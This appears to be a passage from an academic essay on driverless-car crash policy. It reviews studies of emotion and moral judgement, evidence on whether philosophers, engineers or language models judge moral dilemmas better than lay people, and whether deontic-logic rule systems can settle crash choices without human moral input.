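Greene has a broader argument that might apply better to cars. He compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional responses, which work well for familiar problems because trial and error has shaped them through evolution, culture or personal experience. The manual mode is deliberate reasoning, which is slower but more flexible. Greene concludes that people should not rely on emotional intuition when a problem is fundamentally new. He develops this view in a later article, *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014).

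*Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity. The notion is difficult to apply to crash policy, because whether the problem counts as familiar depends on how one describes it. No earlier society had to write a policy for millions of cars, and software that distributes risk across a fleet is new. But crash policy can also be described as a case of someone endangering other people for his own convenience, which is a familiar problem, and resentment of him may be a well-tested response.

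Greene advises people to reason carefully, and lay people can do that if they have time and information. Even if he is right, his argument counts against basing a policy on snap answers to pictures of crashes, but gives no reason to exclude the public from a longer discussion.

### People with damage to emotional areas of the brain

If emotion mostly distorts moral judgement, people who feel less should judge better. In the best-known relevant study, from 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave 50 scenarios to three groups: six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps to process emotion; 12 patients with brain damage elsewhere; and 12 healthy people. The six patients answered much like the others when the scenario was impersonal, or when the harm was obviously wrong, such as a parent abandoning a baby to avoid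 looking after it. But they were more willing to harm one person directly to save several.

This supports Greene's claim that emotion contributes to the usual refusal, although six patients is a small group. Measurements of sweating also support the claim. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who sweat more in response to such dilemmas are less willing to endorse the harm, and that patients with ventromedial damage endorse it without showing this reaction beforehand.

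However, damage to this region can make people more reactive as well as less emotional. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes how the patients behaved in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, although a player who cared only about the money would accept them. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) notes that the region's precise function remains unclear. We therefore cannot treat these patients as ordinary reasoners who lack feelings.

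They also don't seem to be better judges. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, reports that they tend to ignore what someone intended and judge an act mainly by its outcome. This would be a serious defect in a car regulator. A regulator who looked only at outcomes would see nothing wrong with a company selling recklessly written software that, by luck, had not yet killed anyone.

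Damage to a different region has the opposite effect on responses to sacrificial dilemmas. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, studied patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. These patients approved of sacrificing one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and skin measurements showed that they were more emotionally aroused. So arousal and refusal go together in both groups of patients. But this is evidence only about what moves people towards one answer or the other. To judge whether the arousal helped or hindered them, a researcher would first have to know which answer was right.

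### Damasio's patients

The American neurologist Antonio Damasio studied how such patients run their own lives. One of them, whom he called Elliot, had frontal lobe damage from a brain tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could discuss moral problems sensibly in the laboratory. In his own life, he lost his job, went bankrupt in a foolish business venture and divorced twice. He could spend a whole afternoon wondering how to sort some papers. Damasio concluded that Elliot could describe his options but no longer felt strongly enough about any of them to choose well.

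Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others tested this idea with a card game in 1997. Ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage chose cards from four decks. Two decks offered large wins but even larger losses. The healthy players gradually learned to avoid these, and began to sweat slightly before reaching for them. The patients did not show this reaction and kept choosing from the bad decks, some even after they could explain why the decks were bad. Later researchers have disputed whether the healthy players' reactions came before they understood the game.

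These findings challenge the view that people without feelings would reason as well as everyone else, or better. They are less relevant to public policy than they first appear, because Elliot and the card players were making decisions about their own interests. Brain damage can also impair planning and learning, so the patients' mistakes may not be due to a lack of emotion. But Berker rightly points out that Greene and Singer cite patients with such damage as evidence for the dual-process theory, then recommend ignoring the emotional responses that these patients lack. In effect, they are telling people to become more like patients who often make disastrous decisions in their own lives.

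### Psychopathic traits and impartial concern

Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro looked for a similar pattern among healthy people. In 2011 they gave 208 students 14 dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, along with several personality questionnaires. Students who approved of more sacrifices tended to score higher for psychopathic traits, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and the belief that life is meaningless.

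The study shows that approval of a sacrifice is poor evidence of superior moral reasoning. It does not show that consequentialism is false, or that people who accept it are psychopaths. Someone can support a good policy for bad reasons. Studies of other groups support the same caution about such approval. In *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012) compared 20 alcohol-dependent patients with 20 healthy people and found that the patients were more willing to do harm for the greater good. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links the same tendency to alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own emotions, and attributes it to weaker concern for other people.

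In 2015 Guy Kahane and colleagues asked whether people who approve of sacrificing one person to save several also care impartially about everyone, as a consequentialist should. They ran four studies, each with at least a couple of hundred online participants. People who were more willing to make the sacrifice were not generally more altruistic. They tended to be more tolerant of dishonest business practices, to identify less with humanity as a whole, and to say they would give less of a windfall to charity. Many of them may have chosen to kill one to save five because they objected only weakly to killing, rather than because they strongly wanted to save lives.

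Some of Greene's collaborators disagree, and a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced in 2013 helps to explain why. It uses pairs of dilemmas in which harming somebody leads to the better overall result in one dilemma but not in the other. If a person rejects a share *a* of the harms that do not lead to the better result and a share *b* of those that do, her concern for outcomes is *a − b*, and her aversion to causing harm is *b* divided by (1 − (*a − b*)).

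Two invented people, Anna and Ben, each reject 40% of the harms that lead to the better result. Anna rejects 90% of the other harms, so her concern for outcomes is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her aversion to harm is 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Ben rejects only 50% of the other harms, so his concern for outcomes is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and his aversion to harm is 0.4 / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.44. On an ordinary survey, they would score as equally consequentialist, since both accept 60% of the harms that lead to the better result. But Ben cares less than Anna about consequences and is less reluctant to hurt people.

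Conway, Greene and others used this method in a 2018 paper. They concluded that sacrificial judgements partly reflect real concern for the greater good, while people with antisocial traits stand out mainly for their weaker aversion to harm. This partly answers Kahane and shows why a government should not select crash committee members for their lack of feeling. It might get several Bens, who would vote for a policy that minimised deaths but might also tolerate one that killed people for very little benefit.

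### Fear and neglect of probability

Research on public attitudes to risk gives critics a better case than trolley problems do. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that people who feel strong fear tend to think about how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. He calls this probability neglect. He cites a 2001 experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a painful electric shock or the loss of $20. The table gives the median answers.

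| What people wanted to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The risk in the second column is 99 times as great. People would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing the money, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. These answers were hypothetical, but people seem to make a similar mistake after real disasters. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving was more dangerous. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra road deaths within a year.

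Sunstein concludes that democracies should respond to people's considered values but not to their panics. He wants technically trained officials to compare the costs and benefits of regulation, so that governments do not spend heavily on tiny but frightening risks while neglecting larger, less frightening ones.

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, objects that a calculation of costs and benefits leaves out much of what matters morally. Two technologies could cause the same number of deaths, but one might endanger people who chose to use it and benefit from it, while the other endangered people who did neither. In her view, emotions such as sympathy and indignation help people notice this difference. She doesn't claim that feelings are always right, but she thinks people can examine them, discuss them and correct one with another, as when sympathy for a stranger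 overcomes fear of him.

The American legal scholar Dan Kahan defends emotion on slightly different grounds. He argues that people with different cultural values fear different risks because those risks mean different things to them. Someone who prizes individual independence may see a gun as protection, while someone who prizes equality and solidarity may see it as a threat. On his account, emotion helps people perceive what a risk means for the things they value, so it is not merely a failure to calculate. In a 2009 study, he and his colleagues gave Americans balanced information about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. Their opinions divided according to cultural outlook instead of converging.

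This finding also counts against trusting people's emotions about risk, since the danger of nanotechnology does not depend on the values of the person reading about it. Sunstein replied to Kahan and his co-authors that many of the disputes they call cultural involve mistaken beliefs about facts, and that governments should not defer to such beliefs. He seems right, since fear is a bad way to estimate how often a car's brakes fail. But engineers cannot learn from brake failure rates whether a passenger who chose to travel by car should bear more of the danger than a child on the pavement. The indignation Roeser describes might help people make that choice.

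Emotions can mislead people about values as well as facts. Greene observes that people feel a stronger duty to help a victim in front of them than a distant one known only as a statistic. The Moral Machine's visitors favoured executives over homeless people, and if contempt lay behind this preference, an integral emotion seriously distorted their moral judgement. Roeser's view therefore needs some test other than strength of feeling for distinguishing contempt from compassion.

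### Emotion in a policy set months ahead

People who write a crash policy can feel dread even though they are not under fire like Arkin's soldiers. One kind of crash can frighten them so much that they forget about the others.

Suppose a driverless car kills a child who ran out from behind a van, and millions of people see the video. They demand that cars brake hard whenever the software detects that a child might be nearby. Engineers estimate that the change would save two children a year but cause five other deaths, because drivers behind would run into the braking cars. These figures are invented, but such a choice is realistic. People who had seen only the video would probably neglect the five deaths, as Sunstein would predict.

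A regulator could show people both figures and ask for a decision a few weeks later. If most then changed their minds, the original demand probably did rest on a mistake about the facts. If they still wanted the change because children cannot protect themselves from traffic, the regulator could not dismiss this as probability neglect, because they would know the probabilities and disagree about how to weigh the deaths. The regulator might still think them wrong, since five families would lose someone to spare two others, but it would need a moral argument to show it.

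Too little emotion can also distort moral judgement. An engineer who works with injury statistics every day may treat a pedestrian's death as one more unit in a total. Talking to a bereaved parent could make her notice that the victims gained nothing from the cars, or that most of them lived beside the same badly designed road, though it will not improve her estimate of how many pedestrians die. It could also make her give too much weight to the one family she has met, so it is sensible for her to hear from people in different positions, including passengers and the relatives of people who died in rear-end collisions.

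### Evidence that could settle the question

Most experiments on emotion and moral judgement record whether people choose to sacrifice someone. More of these experiments will not settle whether emotion makes judgement better or worse, because people disagree about which choice is right. Researchers need measures that both sides would accept before seeing the results. These might include whether people understand the probabilities, treat equivalent cases alike, ignore factors that nearly everyone considers irrelevant, and stand by their decision a month later.

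Researchers could then randomly divide a few thousand people into groups to discuss a realistic crash policy. Some groups would get only statistics, some only testimony from victims and passengers, and some both. If people who heard testimony did worse on every measure, even when they also had the statistics, critics of emotion would have good evidence. If they understood the figures as well as the others did and also noticed morally important facts the others missed, Roeser would have the stronger case. A mixed result is quite likely. Testimony might, for example, help people notice unfairness but also make them give too much weight to the victims they heard from.

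The experiment would also have to include engineers and ethicists, to test whether emotion distorts the public's judgement more than theirs. It could not show which deaths should count for more, so some of the dispute would still depend on moral argument.

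## Whether experts judge moral dilemmas better than other people

The case for leaving crash policy to experts assumes that some people judge moral questions better than most. Peter Singer thought anyone with moral training and time to think would do so, while David Archard denied that philosophers are moral experts. Neither tested his view on actual philosophers. An expert might have sounder intuitions about particular cases, reason better from those intuitions, or behave better, and someone with one of these abilities may lack the others. For example, a person could spot every flaw in an argument about a crash and still start from a verdict she holds only because of how an official worded the question.

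### Intuitions and the order of cases

Since people disagree about which verdicts are right, researchers check whether verdicts change with something irrelevant, such as the order of the cases. Lay people's verdicts often do. Philosophers who rely on intuitions reply that philosophical training makes intuitions more reliable, so lay people's mistakes don't discredit philosophers, just as a shopper's bad arithmetic doesn't discredit mathematicians. Rini calls this reply the expertise defence in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*.

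The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have run the best-known tests of this defence. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found that the order in which familiar cases were presented swayed professional philosophers about as much as it swayed two comparison groups. They then looked for conditions in which expertise might help. For a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

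Each participant rated two cases about a runaway boxcar on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was the switch case. In the other, someone saved five people either by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or by using a lever to drop a person there. Half the participants were also told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and different versions and wordings of the case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others.

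On average, participants rated pulling the switch 3.2 when they saw that case first and 4.2 when they saw it second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. The rating for pushing the hiker changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The order therefore affected how many people rated both cases the same.

| Participants and cases | Same rating, switch case first | Same rating, switch case second |
|---|---|---|
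| Everyone who saw pushing and the switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw dropping and the switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Philosophers showed about the same order effects as other academics. In one analysis, the effect looked smaller among philosophers, but the difference could easily have been chance. The effect also didn't shrink among people who had reflected, who already knew the trolley problem, or who said they had a stable opinion about it. It was larger among ethics specialists than among other philosophers. This comparison included only 99 specialists, so they may not really be more susceptible, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that specialising in ethics gives much protection.

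The average preferences of the Moral Machine's visitors hardly changed between the first dilemma and the thirteenth, but this does not show that the visitors were steadier than philosophers. The site chose dilemmas at random, so earlier cases could have pushed different visitors in opposite directions and left the average where it was. Such effects can cancel out when many people see cases in varied orders, which is an advantage over a committee that works through one agenda together.

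### Wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested a framing effect. Participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people, or a nuclear accident that would kill 600. In the disease case, they could save 200 people for certain, or gamble on a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saving nobody. Both options save 200 people on average. Some participants read how many people would "be saved", and others read how many would "die". The table gives the share who chose the gamble in the first such case they saw.

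| Group | "Die" | "Saved" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

Framing affected philosophers slightly more than other people. That gap may well be chance, but there is no sign that philosophers did better, even though most of them said they already knew about framing effects. An official who briefs a committee of ethicists on a new braking rule could therefore influence their choice by choosing whether to report the lives it would save or the deaths that would remain.

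The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be rational. If people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the certain option looks better than it does when they read that 600 will die. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second case participants saw, but the answers there moved towards an even split. They also think experts would have known the numbers were exact. Their reply is persuasive, although they accept that there may be another rational explanation.

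In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and lay people. They preregistered the experiment, which means they recorded their methods before collecting data. In one case, a shark is heading for five swimmers, and a man on a pier can divert it by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated the same claim with an ending that mentioned the fisherman being killed instead.

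Across all five cases, the wording swayed both philosophers and lay people. The effect looked larger among lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the strictest test, philosophers were susceptible only to the disease framing, while lay people were susceptible to both the disease and shark framings. Horvath and Wiegmann regard the shark case as a genuine advantage for philosophers, but a small one, because nobody could have predicted where it would appear without an experiment. Wiegmann later conceded that the result would no longer be significant if they corrected for having tested several effects, though he still expected it to hold up. Even without that correction, a significant effect in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ.

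A smaller study suggested that philosophers have biases of their own, but its result was probably due to chance. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, asked 62 philosophers and 40 students about a captain who will shoot twenty captives unless a visitor shoots one of them. When the visitor was "you", 36% of philosophers thought the visitor had a duty to shoot, but only 9% did when he was called Jim. The students leaned the other way, with 19% for "you" and 53% for Jim. If the effect were real, an ethicist's judgment about a driverless car would depend on whether she pictured herself inside it. But Horvath and Wiegmann's larger experiment found no clear effect of this kind in either group.

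### The difference between a survey answer and a considered view

The best defence of moral experts is that their published views are more considered than their answers to a survey. Someone who writes a paper about the footbridge case may spend years comparing it with dozens of others, while colleagues try to refute her. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their own results surprising and would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson to change her mind about the two cases because someone had reversed their order. A crash committee works more like the author of a paper than like someone answering a survey. Germany's ethics commission, for example, had nine months.

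Some evidence supports this defence. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. In the 2015 study, about 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine when they saw the switch case first, and 62% when they saw it second. The 2012 study found a difference of 16 percentage points, so the evidence is mixed, but philosophers may well hold their general principles more firmly than their verdicts on cases.

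However, publishing work on a dilemma may not remove a philosopher's early bias about it. Philosophers usually meet the switch case before the footbridge case, and people are more likely to rate the two differently when they read them in that order. If that first impression lasts, a philosopher could spend a career explaining a difference that would have seemed smaller to her if she had read the footbridge case first. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

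The analogy with mathematics also fails here. A mathematician can check a hunch by trying to prove it. As Tobia and colleagues point out, there is no generally accepted way of checking moral claims, and most of the methods philosophers favor rely on intuitions again. Ethicists' considered views may be more reliable than other people's, but their defenders have yet to show it. They would also have to compare those views with the views of lay people who had spent just as long on the question.

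### Reasoning and argument

Philosophers have a better record on reasoning. Jonathan Livengood and colleagues reported in 2010 that philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of simple sums with tempting wrong answers. The best-known question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. In 1991 the psychologist Deanna Kuhn found that graduate students in philosophy were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than the other groups she tested, which included schoolteachers.

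Good reasoners may be more likely to choose philosophy. Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez examined this in 2025 with data on more than half a million American students. Philosophy students started with some advantages, but even after adjustment for these, they scored higher than students of other subjects on verbal and logical reasoning. This suggests the training itself helps. It may need to be long, since a 1986 study by Patricia Cheng and colleagues found that a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve students' performance on a standard logic puzzle.

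Skill in logic is useful for crash policy. A trained reasoner is more likely to notice that a rule for maximising survivors would penalise people who wear seat belts, or that two clauses of a draft conflict. But a good reasoner can also find plausible arguments for a poor verdict. In the 2015 study, philosophers who had judged the trapdoor case were more likely than those who had judged the push case to say that harming someone face to face is better than harming them less personally (32% against 22%). The other academics showed no clear difference. Philosophers may be quicker to adjust their principles to fit the cases they have just judged.

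In blind comparisons of moral reasoning, 586 online assessors rated professional philosophers no better than lay people on any of five tasks (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, *Discerning What Matters*, 2025). The philosophers, lay people and six language models responded to 12 new stories that mixed morally important details with irrelevant ones. The tasks were to identify what mattered, explain why, weigh it up, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know.

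This result is weaker than it sounds because Kilov and colleagues compared the philosophers' answers with only the best of several lay answers to each story, not with a typical one. They also used only nine philosophers' answers, and lay assessors may have overlooked some of their strengths. Even so, the result suggests that a government could find lay people who reason well about unfamiliar cases if it looked for them.

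### How ethicists behave

Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust investigated whether ethicists behave better than other people. In a survey they published in 2009, philosophers on the whole did not think the ethicists they knew behaved substantially better than their other colleagues. For a study published in 2014, Schwitzgebel and Rust asked 573 professors about matters such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with their mothers, and checked some of the answers against records. Overall, the ethicists behaved much like the other professors. For example, about 60% of the ethicists thought it was wrong to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy, but the ethicists were not detectably less likely to have eaten one at their last evening meal.

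A doctor who smokes can still know that smoking causes cancer, so these findings are weak evidence of whether ethicists would write good rules. They are more relevant to whether ethicists would resist temptation, such as generous pay from a carmaker that hopes they will approve software that favours its customers. Ethicists do not seem to follow their own principles unusually well, so a government should require them to declare such payments, as it would anyone else.

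### Experts on driverless cars

The people who build driverless cars know more than ethicists about sensors and braking, but this does not seem to give them settled moral views. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, most of whom had worked on developing the cars. The interviewers described two crashes. In one, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of a car, which can either hit the boulder and kill the occupant or swerve and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewer changed the details, for example by adding people or saying that someone was pregnant, to see whether the expert's answer would change.

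Thirteen experts kept their answers to both cases, eight changed both, and eight changed one. Another 11 wavered without settling on a new position, and six avoided the question. One of those six suggested that a car should toss a coin if it had no information about the people in front of it.

Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives, and ten put great weight on obeying the rules of the road. Some favoured steering towards one person rather than a group because software can predict one person's movements more easily. Few lay people would think of this technical reason, and it may be a good one. However, another expert considered how saving a busload of children would look for the company, which is no reason to think that saving them is right.

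Changing an answer in this study is not a sign of bias, because a sensible person may well reconsider if five more people appear in the road. The order in which two cases are presented, by contrast, gives no reason to reconsider. Milford and colleagues also varied their challenges between interviews and interviewed no lay people, so the study cannot show whether these experts are more consistent than the public.

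The experts claimed little moral authority. *Bearing the weight* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2024), an earlier paper on 24 experts in Switzerland, found only one who had thought in a structured way about the basis of their moral views. Eleven attributed their sense of right and wrong to their upbringing. Twelve accepted that people in their position bore some responsibility for how the cars behave, but many did not want their own morals programmed into the cars. They wanted a clear and simple ethical framework from industry or government. As long as carmakers write the crash policy, people who would rather not make these moral choices have to make them.

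### Advice from language models

Even if human experts are only modestly better than other people at judging moral dilemmas, a machine might have a larger advantage. Language models are the obvious candidates because they were trained on far more moral argument than anyone could read. They are very different from software that follows a fixed rule, but a regulator could consult one while writing a crash policy.

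People rate language models' moral advice highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans who didn't know the source of each answer tended to prefer the moral reasoning of GPT-4, released in 2023, to that of university students. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, released in 2024, with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times ethics column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. According to The Decoder, the study used 900 raters and 50 dilemmas, and the model had no clear lead on nuance.

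These ratings measure perceived expertise. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says it is wrong to assume that crowd workers' average verdict, after a casual reading, is more reliable than the judgement of Appiah, who has thought long and hard about his answers. He is right that popularity is a poor test. Popularity is also an awkward test for anyone who wants to exclude the public from crash policy as incompetent, because it relies on the public to recognise good moral advice.

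Another objection is that raters respond to style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* raises this about the study by Aharoni and colleagues, whose human answers came from students. Meincke and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They also chose dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release. People then compared the two answers without knowing who had written them.

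| Raters | Share of choices that favoured GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Lay people recruited online | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Academics and clergy with expertise in ethics | 55.5% |

Only the lay people had a clear preference, and just 11 experts made this comparison. Style therefore does not seem to explain all of the model's appeal. But a model that imitates a thoughtful columnist may copy his tone better than his judgement. People also follow advice that comes without reasons. *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found that users were no more likely to follow a chatbot's moral advice when it came with an argument, even when they thought the advice came from a human moral adviser.

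### Whether the models reason well

Kilov and colleagues tried to measure actual moral reasoning in six AI models from 2024 or early 2025. On stories already published by other researchers, all six did at least as well as lay people on every task. On new stories with irrelevant details, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than lay people at picking out what mattered. This is a serious weakness because real crashes involve plenty of irrelevant detail, though newer models may have overcome it.

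*MoReBench* (2025) uses a stricter standard than popularity. For each of its 1,000 dilemmas, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy listed points that a good answer should cover or avoid. Another AI checks a model's answer against the list. Leading models covered a disappointing share of the points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the test underestimated the models, because the experts wrote lists while the models wrote essays. When they asked models to write lists too, the scores rose sharply. The table gives the weighted percentage of the experts' points that each model covered in a sample of 100 dilemmas.

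| Model | Year of release | In an essay | In a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than previous work suggested. They also criticize the human lists, 44% of which broke MoReBench's rule that the points should be general enough to apply to different answers. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. This criticism is reasonable, and it shows that experts can make mistakes even when writing the standard.

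But the table also shows that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more of the experts' points in a list than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its essays were far worse. Listing considerations therefore seems fairly easy. For a crash policy, almost any model could mention the passengers, the pedestrians, the traffic law and the number of lives, but the hard part is deciding how much each should count. Zhu and Lazar claim only partial support for the view that the models can reach a reasonable recommendation. They also report that the experts missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of the experts', but they relied partly on GPT-5.4 to judge this, and its own lists came out best.

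Models also have biases. PsyPost reports on a study in which they favoured inaction over action even more strongly than people do. They also showed a bias between "yes" and "no" that people did not share, so the phrasing of a question could change their advice. Emotional context can apparently sway models too, as people worry it sways voters. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

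Training a model on experts' judgements also raises the problem of which experts to choose. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program by the Andersons and a colleague that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on sample cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the judgement of the one who had trained it. Modern models can learn from many people's opinions, but someone still has to decide which answers to reward. If a model is rewarded for agreeing with ethicists, a high score is evidence of good judgement only to the extent that the ethicists themselves have good judgement.

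### A fairer test of expertise

Most of these studies compare trained people with lay people who have had little time and no briefing. A fairer test would resemble the work of a crash committee, with groups of ethicists, engineers and lay people given the same facts about a realistic policy and several weeks to discuss it. Some groups of each kind would read how many lives each option saves, and others how many people die. If the wording still changed the lay groups' final policies but not the ethicists', that would support the expertise defence, which currently lacks such evidence.

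An editor could then rewrite each group's reasons in a uniform style, and the groups could exchange them. The researchers would have to hide who wrote what, so that nobody deferred to an author's title. If lay groups often changed their policies after reading the ethicists' reasons, and ethicists rarely changed theirs after reading the lay groups', that would be some evidence that ethicists notice things that others miss. The researchers could also include a language model's reasons in the exchange.

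Models also need to be tested on whether they can apply moral principles correctly to particular situations. *Position* (2026) distinguishes this from whether they share human values, and argues that current tests concentrate on values. For cars, researchers could give a model the German ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics and ask which of several hundred crash policies break it. Some policies would break it openly, by using age, and others indirectly, by giving less protection to anyone who walks slowly. Lawyers could agree on many of the answers in advance, and ethicists and briefed lay people could take the same test. If the lay people did as well as the ethicists, a government could get most of the benefit of expertise by briefing lay people.

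## Whether logical rules can settle a crash without human moral input

Engineers and philosophers have built several systems that apply explicit rules to stated facts and reach a definite verdict by steps that anyone can check. Such systems might appeal to someone who doubts both the ethicists and the public. But in each one, a person supplies a moral value at some point, and the verdict can change with that value.

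### One crash and three manoeuvres

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a driverless car carrying one passenger, with a cyclist nearby. The car can brake in its lane (A), swerve into a barrier (B) or swerve towards the cycle lane (C). The table gives each person's probability of death, using invented figures. The expected number of deaths is the sum of the three probabilities.

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Passenger | Cyclist | Expected deaths | Largest individual risk |
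|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B: swerve into barrier | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| C: swerve towards cycle lane | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

If this crash happened a hundred times, option A would kill about 31 people, B 22 and C 18. A rule that minimises expected deaths selects C, although the cyclist would be in no danger unless the car turned towards her. A rule that minimises the largest risk to any one person selects B. The rule "stay in lane and brake" selects A, which kills the most people but is the easiest for everyone else on the road to predict.

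The argument for C runs as follows:

1. The car ought to take the manoeuvre with the fewest expected deaths.
2. C has the fewest expected deaths.
3. Therefore the car ought to take C.

The argument is valid, and so are the matching arguments for A and B. Anyone who prefers B has to reject line 1, and calculation cannot show that she is mistaken. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. Logicians have since found some odd exceptions to the rule that nobody can validly derive an "ought" from an "is", but none that would help decide what a car should do in a crash.

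Some philosophers have hoped that reason could supply line 1 as well. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone affected would want the best average result. In this crash her risk of death would be about 10% under A, 7% under B and 6% under C, so she would choose C. John Rawls thought that people behind his veil of ignorance should not assume equal chances, and should make the worst position as good as possible. He meant this rule for the basic institutions of a society, but applied to the crash it favours B. The two men started from nearly the same thought experiment but disagreed about what it is rational to choose. Kant's test is whether one could want everybody to follow a rule. It doesn't settle the choice either, because one could want every car to minimise total deaths or every car to minimise the largest risk.

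### Proving that an action is permissible

Deontic logic, which the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright developed in the 1950s, adds obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed using it to control robots. In their proposal, people choose an ethical code, programmers translate it into deontic logic, and the robot may do only what it can prove the code permits.

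For example, a code might forbid steering into an occupied cycle lane. If the car's sensors detect that the lane is occupied, and C would take the car into it, the software can prove that the code forbids C, and an inspector could check every line of the proof. But somebody had to put that rule in the code, and a code without it might permit C. Bringsjord and his colleagues acknowledged this. In their main example, robots care for hospital patients under several alternative codes, one of them harshly utilitarian, and the outcome depends on the code.

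A code can also forbid too much. Suppose it forbids any manoeuvre that gives someone more than a 5% chance of dying. Manoeuvre A would put the pedestrian above that limit, B both the pedestrian and the passenger, and C the cyclist, yet the car has to do one of the three. Standard deontic logic assumes that obligations never conflict, so this code contradicts the facts of the crash. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the car should speed up. Logicians have devised versions that allow obligations to conflict, often by letting a more important obligation override a lesser one, but someone then has to decide which is more important.

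### Learning a principle from agreed cases

With GenEth, a version of the Andersons' software, people don't have to write the principle themselves. An ethicist describes two possible actions by scoring how far each satisfies or violates certain duties, then states which action is right. The software subtracts one action's scores from the other's and searches for thresholds that reproduce the ethicist's verdicts.

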